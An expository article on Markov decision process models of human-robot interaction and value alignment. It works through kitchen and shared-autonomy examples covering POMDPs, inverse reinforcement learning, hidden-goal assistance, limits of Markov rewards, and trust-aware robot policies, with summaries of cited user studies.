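# Markov Decision Process Models of Human-Robot Interaction and Value Alignment

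## States, actions, transitions and where the human fits

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a decision maker can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience to collect reward. Researchers in robotics and AI safety also use it to state precisely what it means for a machine to serve a person whose wishes it does not fully know. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) defines this value alignment problem as making robots optimise for what people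 want. Here, "robot" means any artificial agent, including software assistants, and H and R stand for the human and the robot.

An MDP has only one decision maker, so anyone modeling a human and a robot together has to decide where the human fits in the model. That choice determines which mistakes the robot can make about her.

### One robot and one cup

An MDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition model T(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. R(s, a) is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

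Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from a kitchen counter to a table. The model has three states, with the cup on the counter, on the table, or broken. The task ends in either of the last two. While the cup is on the counter, the robot can carry it to the table or wait. With nobody else in the kitchen, carrying breaks the cup with probability 0.05 and otherwise delivers it, and waiting changes nothing. The reward is 1 for delivering the cup, −9 for breaking it, and 0 for each turn of waiting. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

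The Markov property requires the present state to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If an earlier knock cracked the cup but the state doesn't record cracks, the property fails, because a cracked cup and an intact one can look identical in the model but have different chances of breaking. Adding the crack to the state fixes this. Murphy points out that adding information to the state can always restore the Markov property, if necessary by including the whole past. However, this can make the state set too large to compute with.

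A policy π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. For the best policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], with the sum over s′.

The quantity in square brackets is the action's Q-value, written Q(s, a). It is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the kitchen, only the counter state involves a choice. Reaching has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and ends the task. Waiting gives no reward and returns to the same state, so its value is 0.9V. The equation becomes V = max(0.5, 0.9V), which gives V = 0.5. The robot should reach at once, because waiting one turn first would reduce the value to 0.45. More generally, if the cup breaks with probability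 p, the value of reaching is 1 − 10p. When p is above 0.1, this is negative, so the robot should never reach for the cup, and V = 0.

### The human as a player, or as part of the dynamics

Now a human stands at the same counter and may reach for the cup too. The cup breaks with probability 0.3 if both reach and, as before, 0.05 if only the robot does. If only the human reaches, she takes a sip and puts the cup back.

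One way to include the human is as a second player. The transition model then depends on both actions, T(s′ | s, aH, aR), and the MDP becomes a Markov game. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats this as the general form of human-robot interaction. Each side has its own reward function, which depends on both sides' actions, and neither side necessarily knows the other's. Models differ in what each side knows. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), the robot knows both objectives and the human knows only hers. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), the human has one goal from a finite set, and the robot cannot observe which. In the kitchen, reaching is worth 0.5 to the robot if the human keeps still and 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2 if she reaches too. If they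 share the robot's reward function, the best pair of policies is for the robot to carry and for her to keep her hands down.

The other way is to treat her as part of the world, like a draught or a slippery floor. Her policy πH(aH | s) gives the probability of each of her actions, and the modeller averages over it:

T′(s′ | s, aR) = Σ πH(aH | s) T(s′ | s, aH, aR), with the sum over aH.

The result is an ordinary MDP in which only the robot makes decisions. If the human reaches 40% of the time, a reaching robot breaks the cup with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. Reaching is then worth −0.5, so the robot should wait.

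Suppose she grows cautious, perhaps after a near collision, and now reaches only 10% of the time. The breakage rate falls to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. Reaching is now worth 0.25 to the robot, so it should carry the cup. But a robot that learned its dynamics from her old behaviour still uses a breakage rate of 0.15 and keeps waiting. Its transition model is wrong even though the cup, gripper and counter haven't changed, because the model treats her habits as part of the physics. The error is also hard for the robot to discover, because if it never reaches, it never observes how rarely the cup would break. The opposite error leads to more broken cups. A robot that learned the 0.075 rate from a cautious human will keep reaching after she turns bold, and lose 0.5 on average when it expects to gain 0.25.

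Averaging the human's actions into the transition dynamics is exact as long as her decision rule stays fixed, as Malik and colleagues' derivation shows. The rule may depend on the current state, her own goal and even the robot's current action. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explicitly assumes that the human's policy is stationary, so the robot may treat a two-player game as an MDP. The condition fails once the human plans around what the robot will do later, because her action probabilities, and therefore the dynamics, then depend on the plan the robot wants to evaluate.

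People adjust their actions to what robots do. If a car starts to merge in front of a driver, she brakes. Dragan observes that self-driving cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid may never manage to merge on a highway, or may get stuck at four-way stops. Dragan and her colleagues instead gave a car a model in which the human driver plays a best response, meaning she takes the actions that earn her the most reward given the car's plan. In a driving simulator, people reacted in ways that earned this car significantly more reward than a car that treated them as obstacles. The human in this model pursues her own reward but does not try to influence the car. Dragan does not model the full game because it is intractable to compute, has many equilibria when the two rewards differ, and would poorly describe how people make everyday decisions.

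Even so, models that average over human behavior are popular because they are easy to learn from data. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) estimates the outcomes of human actions as transition probabilities from ten simulated trials of each of 11 cooking and cleaning tasks, then refines them over later trials. Murphy describes the same approach in groups of learning programs, where each program treats the others as part of its environment.

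A model of the human partner is useful, but much of its value depends on its accuracy. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) shows this in a simplified version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together, but when paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. A planning algorithm also benefited from taking the human into account, but only when it had the exact human model it was playing with. The same pattern appeared with real players, but less strongly.

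If a human's policy changes over time, the modeller can include that change in the state. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) does this for a human who learns the payoffs of the robot's actions over repeated rounds. For each action, the state records one of three conditions: the robot has not taken it yet, the robot has taken it but cannot tell whether the human has learned its payoffs, or the human has learned them. The human's learning then becomes a probabilistic state transition, which makes the process Markov again, but each additional action triples the number of states.

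That repair needs a theory of how she changes, which can be complicated. The simulated human in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) gradually becomes more conservative while she is uncertain about the robot, and switches abruptly to aggressive behaviour once the robot has been predictable for six steps in a row. These rules follow experimental findings that people exploit predictable robots. In a kitchen with such a human, the robot's predictability would push the 10% back up.

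### Hidden states and hidden wishes

A cautious mood is also something the robot cannot see. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers this case. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation model O(z | s′, a), the probability of signal z when action a has led to state s′. The decision maker holds a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

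b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), with the sum over s.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one rescales the results to add up to 1. According to Murphy, the belief contains all the information about the past that an optimal policy requires, though computing the belief and that policy exactly is intractable in general.

Suppose the human in the kitchen is either bold (she reaches 40% of the time) or cautious (10%), and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. After two turns in which the robot waits and she keeps still, its belief that she is cautious has risen from 0.5 to 0.69. The average breakage rate under this belief is 0.098, just below the threshold, and reaching now is worth about 0.02 to the robot. But the robot should wait one more turn and reach only if she keeps still again, because the expected value of that plan is about 0.06. Waiting lets the robot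 gather information about the human, which it could not do in the plain MDP.

Her mood is one hidden quantity; what she wants is another. Write θ for the reward parameter, the unknown that fixes her reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ) and so stands for her goal or preferences. To learn about θ from what she does, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how she chooses her actions given θ and the state. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality:

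πH(aH | s, θ) ∝ exp( β QH(s, aH; θ) )

The human is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and the number β sets how likely those mistakes are. According to *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), a β near zero describes a person who chooses at random, and a β that grows without bound describes a perfect optimiser. Suppose reaching for a cup is worth 1 more to the human than keeping still if she wants to drink from it, and 1 less if she wants it on the table. With β = 1, she reaches with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

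Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs this model backwards, from behaviour to reward. In its Bayesian form each observed action updates the belief over θ:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) πH(aH | s, θ)

From even odds, one reach raises the robot's belief that she wants to drink to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88. The value of β determines how much each of her actions counts as evidence. If β were 2, a single reach would raise the belief to 0.88, and if β were 0, the robot would learn nothing. Malik and colleagues point out that IRL also implicitly assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts as an expert would on her own, ignoring the robot's need to learn. Dropping both assumptions leads to the assistance game, in which the human and the robot share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.

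Another weakness of IRL is that it cannot determine from the cautious human's reaches alone why she reaches less often. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, reaching is worth 0.41 less to her than keeping still if she reaches 40% of the time, and 2.20 less if she reaches 10% of the time. If her rate falls from 40% to 10%, the robot could conclude that she has come to dislike reaching more. It could equally conclude that her preferences are unchanged and she has become 5.4 times as consistent in acting on them (a higher β), or that she now expects the robot to move faster. The robot needs an assumption about her to choose between these explanations.

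### What the robot may assume about her

The value alignment problem now has a compact statement. Find a robot policy πR that maximises

E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, aH_t, aR_t; θ) ], with the sum over time steps t,

where θ is the human's, the robot starts with no more than a belief about θ, and her actions come from some policy πH. In an ordinary MDP the decision maker can work out what each outcome is worth. Here the score depends on a number inside someone else's head, and the robot's main evidence about it is her behaviour. What it can learn depends on how the modeller links the two.

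Malik and colleagues write that link as a single product. Let the full state s consist of the visible world x and the parameter θ. Then, in slightly adapted notation,

P(s′, aH | s, πR) = T(x′ | x, aH, aR) × [θ′ = θ] × πH( aH | QH(s, aH, πR) ),

where the square bracket equals 1 if θ has stayed the same and 0 otherwise, and QH is what the human expects from action aH when the robot follows πR. Five assumptions about her are packed into this line:

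1. She knows her reward: QH uses the true θ from the first step.
2. She sees the state: QH uses the actual x.
3. She has the right transition model: the T with which she works out QH is the T that moves the world.
4. She can predict the robot: πR appears inside QH.
5. She keeps the same preferences: the bracket rules out any change in θ.

All five concern what she knows and wants. How reliably she acts on it is a separate matter, which β covers.

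The kitchen example shows why each assumption should be checked separately. She may reach because she has not noticed the robot's arm, because she thinks the cup is unbreakable, or because she expects the robot to give way. A robot that makes all five assumptions cannot consider any of these explanations. It treats the reach as evidence that she wants to drink, so a mistake about what she knows becomes a mistake about what she wants. This is worse than mispredicting her next move, because the robot then optimises for the wrong θ.

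The assumption that the human can predict the robot is perhaps the most demanding of the five in practice. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) explains that a human operator may have an incomplete or inaccurate model of the robot's policy because of limited experience, limited information, and the gap between human and machine computing power. The assumption that preferences stay constant is easier to defend over a short period. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* divides the interaction into windows and keeps the goal fixed only within each one. Preferences that change, or that the human is still discovering, need a different model.

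The modeller specifies the set of states, the two sets of actions, and the set Θ of possible reward parameters by hand before any learning starts, and the robot cannot correct these choices by learning. If the state omits the tea's temperature, no reward function over states and actions can penalise serving tea hot enough to scald. If Θ omits "leave the cup where it is, it belongs to a guest", that preference has a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule its posterior probability stays zero whatever evidence arrives.

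### Preferences that no Markov reward fits

Even the largest Θ may be inadequate, because some preferences fit no reward function of the form R(s, a). Such a function is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered a type of task in which a designer names a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all of these policies are optimal from the start state and all others are worse. They proved that for some pairs of environment and task, no Markov reward meets this condition.

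One of their smaller counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot hangs up a cup every morning and every evening, on the left or the right hook, and the human wants it to use both hooks each day, in either order. Then "left, then right" and "right, then left" are acceptable, but "always left" and "always right" are not. For "left, then right" to be optimal, left must be a best action in the morning and right a best action in the evening. For "right, then left" to be optimal as well, the reverse must also hold. Both actions are then best at both times, so "always left" is optimal too. The Bellman equation determines the best actions separately for each state, so it can't make the evening's choice depend on the morning's.

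Similar cases arose when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward function could express, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

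The obvious reply is to enlarge the state. If the evening state records which hook the robot used in the morning, a Markov reward for the other hook does the job. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists, for preferences over histories of any finite length. Five axioms are necessary and sufficient. Four are the classical conditions of expected utility theory:

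- completeness (any two prospects are comparable),
- transitivity (no cycles),
- independence (mixing both prospects with the same third one leaves their order unchanged),
- continuity (a good and a bad prospect have some mixture exactly as good as any prospect between them).

Under the fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t) but may not reverse it. If all five axioms hold, utility obeys u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), where t · h is the history h with step t put in front. The two-hooks preference breaks the fifth axiom because hanging the cup on the left in the morning reverses which evening is better.

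The later debate is largely about whether people's preferences satisfy these axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that evidence of irrational behavior does not settle it, because people may pursue their goals badly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal under some Markov reward, but that ranking all policies correctly is much harder. They argue that ranking is the fair test, because learning algorithms in complex environments seldom find the optimum and the reward has to order the imperfect policies they do find. By that test, a single reward can represent several objectives only if a fixed weighted sum captures the trade-off. It cannot represent most risk-averse tasks or most tasks about what the robot could have done, such as always being able to return to the start. Shakerinava,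 Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom and obtain rewards with two or more components in strict order of priority. Such a reward would suit someone who would not accept any risk to a child to save any number of cups.

Philosophical critics question the completeness axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that Markov rewards cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, and that a single number cannot represent values with no common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) add that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents.

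The objection about promises is easier to meet than the one about incommensurable values. Promises are a problem of memory, so recording them in the state is enough, though this enlarges the state space as usual. But if a person neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is indifferent between them, a longer record of the past will not supply a preference. A robot that learns θ by Bayes' rule will still tend to settle on whichever member of Θ best predicts her behaviour, and its belief will not reveal that no member of Θ represents her values.

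## A robot that must guess the human's goal

In a simple model of a robot that doesn't know what a human wants, the human has one goal from a finite list, and the robot knows the list but not the goal. For example, the human may be cooking one of eight dishes or looking for one of 226 folders. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this a hidden-goal MDP. The human's goal is a hidden part of the state and her behaviour is part of the dynamics, so the robot is the only decision maker.

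### One goal out of many

A hidden-goal MDP consists of a set of states S, a finite set of goals Θ, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a transition model T(s′ | s, a, θ), a reward function R(s, a, θ), the human's policy πH(aH | s, θ), and starting distributions over states and goals. The human and robot take turns, and the robot may use its turn to do nothing. The goal stays fixed during an episode. The robot observes the state and the human's actions but not θ, and it maximises the expected total reward from the human's point of view.

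The human's policy, πH, need not be optimal in any sense. She may misjudge the world or take detours, and the robot can still help her perfectly if it has the right πH. But πH depends only on the current state and her goal, so she ignores what the robot believes or plans.

If the robot knew the human's goal θ, it would face an ordinary MDP. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs with the same states, one per goal, and the robot has to work out which one it is in. It updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule after each of the human's actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a cook opens the flour cupboard with probability 0.9 if she is making pancakes and 0.3 if she is making an omelette. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, seeing her open the cupboard raises its belief in pancakes to 0.75.

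In practice the robot must also learn the human's policy, πH. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational and acts as if she were alone, then adjust this estimate towards the actions she actually takes. The initial estimate therefore reintroduces assumptions about her competence.

Choosing the best action is much harder than updating the belief, which is easy. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether the robot can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one.

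The result holds even if the dynamics are deterministic, meaning each action has only one possible outcome. Deterministic dynamics are believed to make the same question easier for POMDPs in general, but they don't help here because the human's choices can still be random. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, which the human and the robot take turns setting, the human by flipping a coin and the robot by choice. The human's hidden goal is one of the clauses, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if that clause comes out true. The robot can be sure of this reward only if it can make every clause true however the coins land, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

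In this proof, the human's actions reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late for the robot to help, whereas real people's actions usually reveal their goals sooner.

### Offers she can refuse

Fern and colleagues therefore defined a narrower class, the helper-action MDP. For each action the human can take, the robot has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she would otherwise open herself. If she considers the matching action good for her goal, she takes it and the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, she carries on as if the robot had done nothing. The model thus assumes that she is competent on her own, recognises good help, and is not hindered by bad help.

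Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a rule that doesn't plan beyond the robot's current offer comes close to the best. At each step, the robot discards the goals that the human's behaviour has ruled out and offers the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their initial probabilities.

The rule works because each time she refuses an offer and takes another action, the robot can eliminate goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. If the goals that suited the offer held at least half, her refusal eliminates them. If they held less than half, so did the goals that suit the action she took, because the robot had offered the action most likely to suit her, and only the goals that suit her action survive. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the robot can make at most nine wrong offers in an episode, however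 long it lasts. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty that never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. In some environments, no policy can average fewer wrong offers than half that logarithm.

The guarantee needs wrong offers to be harmless. It says nothing about a robot whose badly timed reach can break a cup.

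### Doors, recipes and folders

Twelve computer science graduate students tried the approach in two computer games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 cells to collect an object, and had to open a door to leave each cell unless the assistant had already opened the right one. Compared with the shortest unassisted route, the assistant saved 55% of their actions when it used a policy learned from their play, and 51% when it planned with a fixed default policy. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

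In the other game, the students cooked one of eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but Fern and colleagues did not let it pour because pouring is irreversible. One version of the assistant saved 64% of the actions. Another, which tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, saved 54%. This game falls outside the helper-action class because the students could not ignore what the assistant did. The savings show that short-sighted help can work outside that class too.

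Planning further ahead helped only a little. With simulated players in the door game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, planning further ahead made no significant difference.

The third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders at a time. Each request took an average of 2.6 clicks with Windows' default behaviour and 1.37 with an existing prediction program, which made one prediction and considered only folders the user had visited and their parent folders. Revising the suggestions after each click reduced the number of clicks to 1.34, considering all folders reduced it to 1.32, and doing both reduced it to 1.23. However, the user was a simulation that accepted every suggestion that shortened its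 path and otherwise took the best route. It was designed to fit the model's assumptions, so the test is weaker evidence about people than the two games.

### Planning as if the goal will soon be known

The hidden-goal model also applies when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, as some people with motor impairments do. In shared autonomy, the person and an automatic system control the robot together. The usual method predicts the person's most likely goal and blends in more help as confidence in the prediction rises. On a crowded table, confidence may stay low until the arm has almost reached the goal, so most of the help may come late.

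Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) instead has the robot help with all the possible goals at once. It treats the goal as the hidden state of a POMDP and the user's joystick inputs as observations. Its human model is a relative of Boltzmann rationality in which the probability of an input sequence falls exponentially with its cost. The belief update uses only the user's inputs and ignores how the arm moved, because otherwise the robot would count its own progress towards an object as evidence that the user wanted it.

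Solving this POMDP exactly is intractable, so the robot uses an approximation called hindsight optimisation, or QMDP:

1. For each goal θ, pretend that the goal is known and compute Qθ(s, a), the cost of taking action a now plus the lowest possible cost of finishing afterwards. This total is the cost-to-go.
2. Average these costs using the current belief: Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) Qθ(s, a), with the sum over θ.
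3. Take the action with the lowest average, update the belief from her next input, and start again.

Suppose the gripper moves on a grid and receives a penalty of 1 each turn, whether it moves or stays. A cup is four squares ahead and two to the left, and a bowl is four squares ahead and two to the right. The robot's prior assigns both objects the same probability of being the human's goal.

| Robot's action | Cost-to-go if she wants the cup | Cost-to-go if she wants the bowl | Average |
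|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Right | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Stay | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot moves forward, which helps with both goals, while its belief is still evenly split between them. A system that waits for a confident prediction would do nothing here. After four such moves the gripper is midway between the objects, and left, right and staying put all have an average cost of 3. She then pushes the joystick left. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, this raises the belief in the cup to 0.88. The average costs become 2.24 for left, 3 for staying and 3.76 for right, so the arm goes left.

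The method's flaw is in its first step. Each Qθ assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next turn on, whatever it does now, so the method gives no value to gathering information about the goal.

Suppose she has let go of the joystick and is waiting. The robot can hand her one of the two objects, with no penalty if it is the right one and a penalty of 10 if it is the wrong one. It can also ask her which she wants, for a penalty of 1, or wait a turn, for a penalty of 0.5. At even odds, handing over an object has an average penalty of 5. The calculation assumes that the robot will know the goal after asking or waiting, and can then hand over the right object without penalty. It therefore gives a total of 1 for asking and 0.5 for waiting, so the robot waits. She gives no input, so the belief stays at even odds and the robot keeps waiting forever. The best policy asks at once, for a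 total penalty of 1.

Javdani and colleagues knew about this flaw but argued that it matters little with a joystick, because the user gives constant input and the robot can learn her goal without taking extra actions to find it out. They also expected people to be frustrated by a robot that treated them as a source of answers or worked against them to get information.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. Many goals begin with the same actions (pancakes and muffins both start with batter), so a robot that only watches may stay uncertain for much of the task. Their robot looks for states in which different goals call for different next actions, and steers the human towards them while making progress on the task. The square midway between cup and bowl is such a state, because she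 has to push left or right from there. In a cooking task with up to 30 meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. Whether people mind being steered probably depends on how far it takes them out of their way.

### Faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a test with ten participants, all experienced in robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to guide a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, picking up each object once with each method. Half of them used blending first. Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021).

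Yet participants did not clearly prefer hindsight optimisation. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, they gave hindsight optimisation 4.1 and blending 4.9. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both went against what Javdani and colleagues had expected. Participants noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimisation, but still felt more in control with blending. One participant had learned to work faster with the new method but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

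Some participants who preferred hindsight optimisation let the arm do most of the moving and gave only small corrections, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the automatic motion. The robot's cost function was based mainly on the time to reach an object, so it could not account for a user's preferences about how the arm got there.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested a harder task, in which 23 people lined up a fork, held by a robot arm, above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to switch modes repeatedly to turn the fork. They tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy five times each. Hindsight optimisation took 18.5 seconds on average. Blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds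 on average, by which time people had usually finished the tedious turning of the fork. Unlike in the easier task, participants ranked hindsight optimisation significantly above blending.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but the robot chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimisation, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. The robot's model included uncertainty only about which bite the user wanted, so it could not treat the user's corrections as evidence that its own measurements were off.

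The 2017 paper also covers a robot that works beside a person instead of under her control. In a gift-wrapping task with 28 participants, the person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped whichever boxes she did not seem to be heading for. With hindsight optimisation, the robot never came within 8 centimetres of her hand, the distance that counted as a collision. A robot that predicted her goal once and then committed to a box was that close 0.44% of the time. However, the task took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimisation and 60.6 seconds with the robot that committed to a box.

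In all these studies, the person's true goal was on the robot's list. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, remove that condition for a joystick-controlled arm. A large language model keeps proposing new goals from a description of the scene, such as "put food in the oven" once the oven is open, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to weigh them by the user's inputs. If the inputs fit none of the proposals, the robot returns full control to the user. Eleven of 12 participants preferred this system to direct control and to two other assistants. Participants finished no faster than with direct control but spent less time working the joystick. The robot contributed only 10% of the combined motion so that users could always override it, which may partly explain why they preferred it.

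### When she can see what the robot believes

Part of the discomfort with automatic help is that the user can't tell what the robot has inferred. If a cup and a tissue lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to one looks like the shortest path to the other, and she has to keep steering in case the robot has guessed wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm's motion reveal its guess. The robot scores each possible motion by how close it brings the arm to the most likely goal θ*, plus a weight λ times

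log πH(aR | s, θ*) − log max πH(aR | s, θ), with the maximum over all other goals θ.

This term is large if a person would plausibly make that motion when they wanted θ* but not when they wanted anything else. In practice, the arm swings slightly wide of the shortest path, away from the object that is not the goal.

In a simulation with 20 participants, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked which of two neighbouring objects the robot had inferred as the goal. Participants answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is about chance, and 96% of the time with moderate legibility. Fifteen people then steered a real robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% but raised the time per trial by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Their average rating of the collaboration rose from 5.3 to 8.2 out of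 10. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot was confident but wrong, and a robot that moves assertively towards the wrong object could be harder to correct.

The drop in effort means that people changed their behaviour once they could see what the robot believed. The human model πH(aH | s, θ) cannot represent this change, because it describes someone who steers towards her goal as if alone, not someone who lets go because the arm is already heading for the right box. The participants in 2015 who left most of the work to the arm were adapting in the same way. Fern and colleagues state that their model assumes the human is oblivious to the assistant. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge in the 2015 paper that they assume users do not adapt, and suggest modelling the interaction as a game between the user and the robot instead.

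A human modeled as part of the environment also has no reason to teach the robot. If the gripper is back at its starting square and she wants the cup, pushing forward first and pushing left first are equally efficient, so a Boltzmann-rational human does each equally often. A push to the left raises the robot's belief that she wants the cup from 0.5 to 0.88, while a push forward leaves it at 0.5. Someone who knew that the robot was guessing would push left first, without losing efficiency. To allow for this, her policy has to depend on the robot's belief as well as on the state and her goal. It does in the assistance games of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), where she is a player with her own strategy.

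## A robot that tracks the human's trust

A modeller can account for people who adapt to the robot, as the joystick users did, by adding to the state a quantity that the robot's actions change and that influences how people behave. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's trust in the robot. In its trust-POMDP, the robot observes the world but has only a belief about how much the human trusts it. Both the human and the robot know the reward function from the start, so there is no hidden goal.

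### One number instead of a history

A person's reaction to a robot may depend on everything it has done so far. Chen and colleagues replace this history with a single number, her trust τ, on a scale from 1 to 7. The state is the pair (x, τ), where x is the visible world. Two further models connect τ to events:

- The trust dynamics P(τ′ | τ, e) give her next trust level after outcome e: the robot succeeded with an object, it failed, or she stepped in.
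- The human policy πH(aH | x, aR, τ) gives the probability that she steps in, once she has seen which object the robot is reaching for.

In one example, a table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each turn the robot reaches for one object, and the human either lets it continue or takes the object herself. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome.

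| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Human intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the human policy, trust determines b, the probability she assigns to the robot succeeding with each type of object. She compares the expected reward of letting the robot continue with the reward of 0 for intervening, and chooses as a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 would. If b is 0.5 for every object, she lets the robot take a bottle with probability 0.62, the can with probability 0.27 and the glass with probability 0.05. If b is 0.9, these probabilities rise to 0.71, 0.80 and 0.86. Trust therefore has little effect on whether she lets the robot take a bottle, but a very large effect on whether she lets it take the glass.

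Chen and colleagues fitted both models to data from 222 online participants who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust, and failures lowered it more when it had been high. The evidence that trust predicts intervention is modest. The policy that included trust fitted the choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it has twice as many parameters per object.

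### Bottles first

Under the policy computed from this model, the robot moves the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared this policy with one that ignores trust and takes the objects in order of reward, starting with the glass. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention reduced the team's reward.

In an online study with 201 participants, who each saw one of the two policies, teams earned significantly more with the trust-POMDP (p = 0.006). People intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten with each policy. Teams again earned more with the trust-POMDP (p = 0.004). Nobody stopped the robot using that policy from taking the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%.

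Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two policies. This is compatible with the model, in which her trust matters most when the robot reaches for the glass. But the ratings also showed an effect the model leaves out: the same success raised trust more early in the task than late. The present trust level therefore does not fully summarize the past, and the Markov property holds only approximately.

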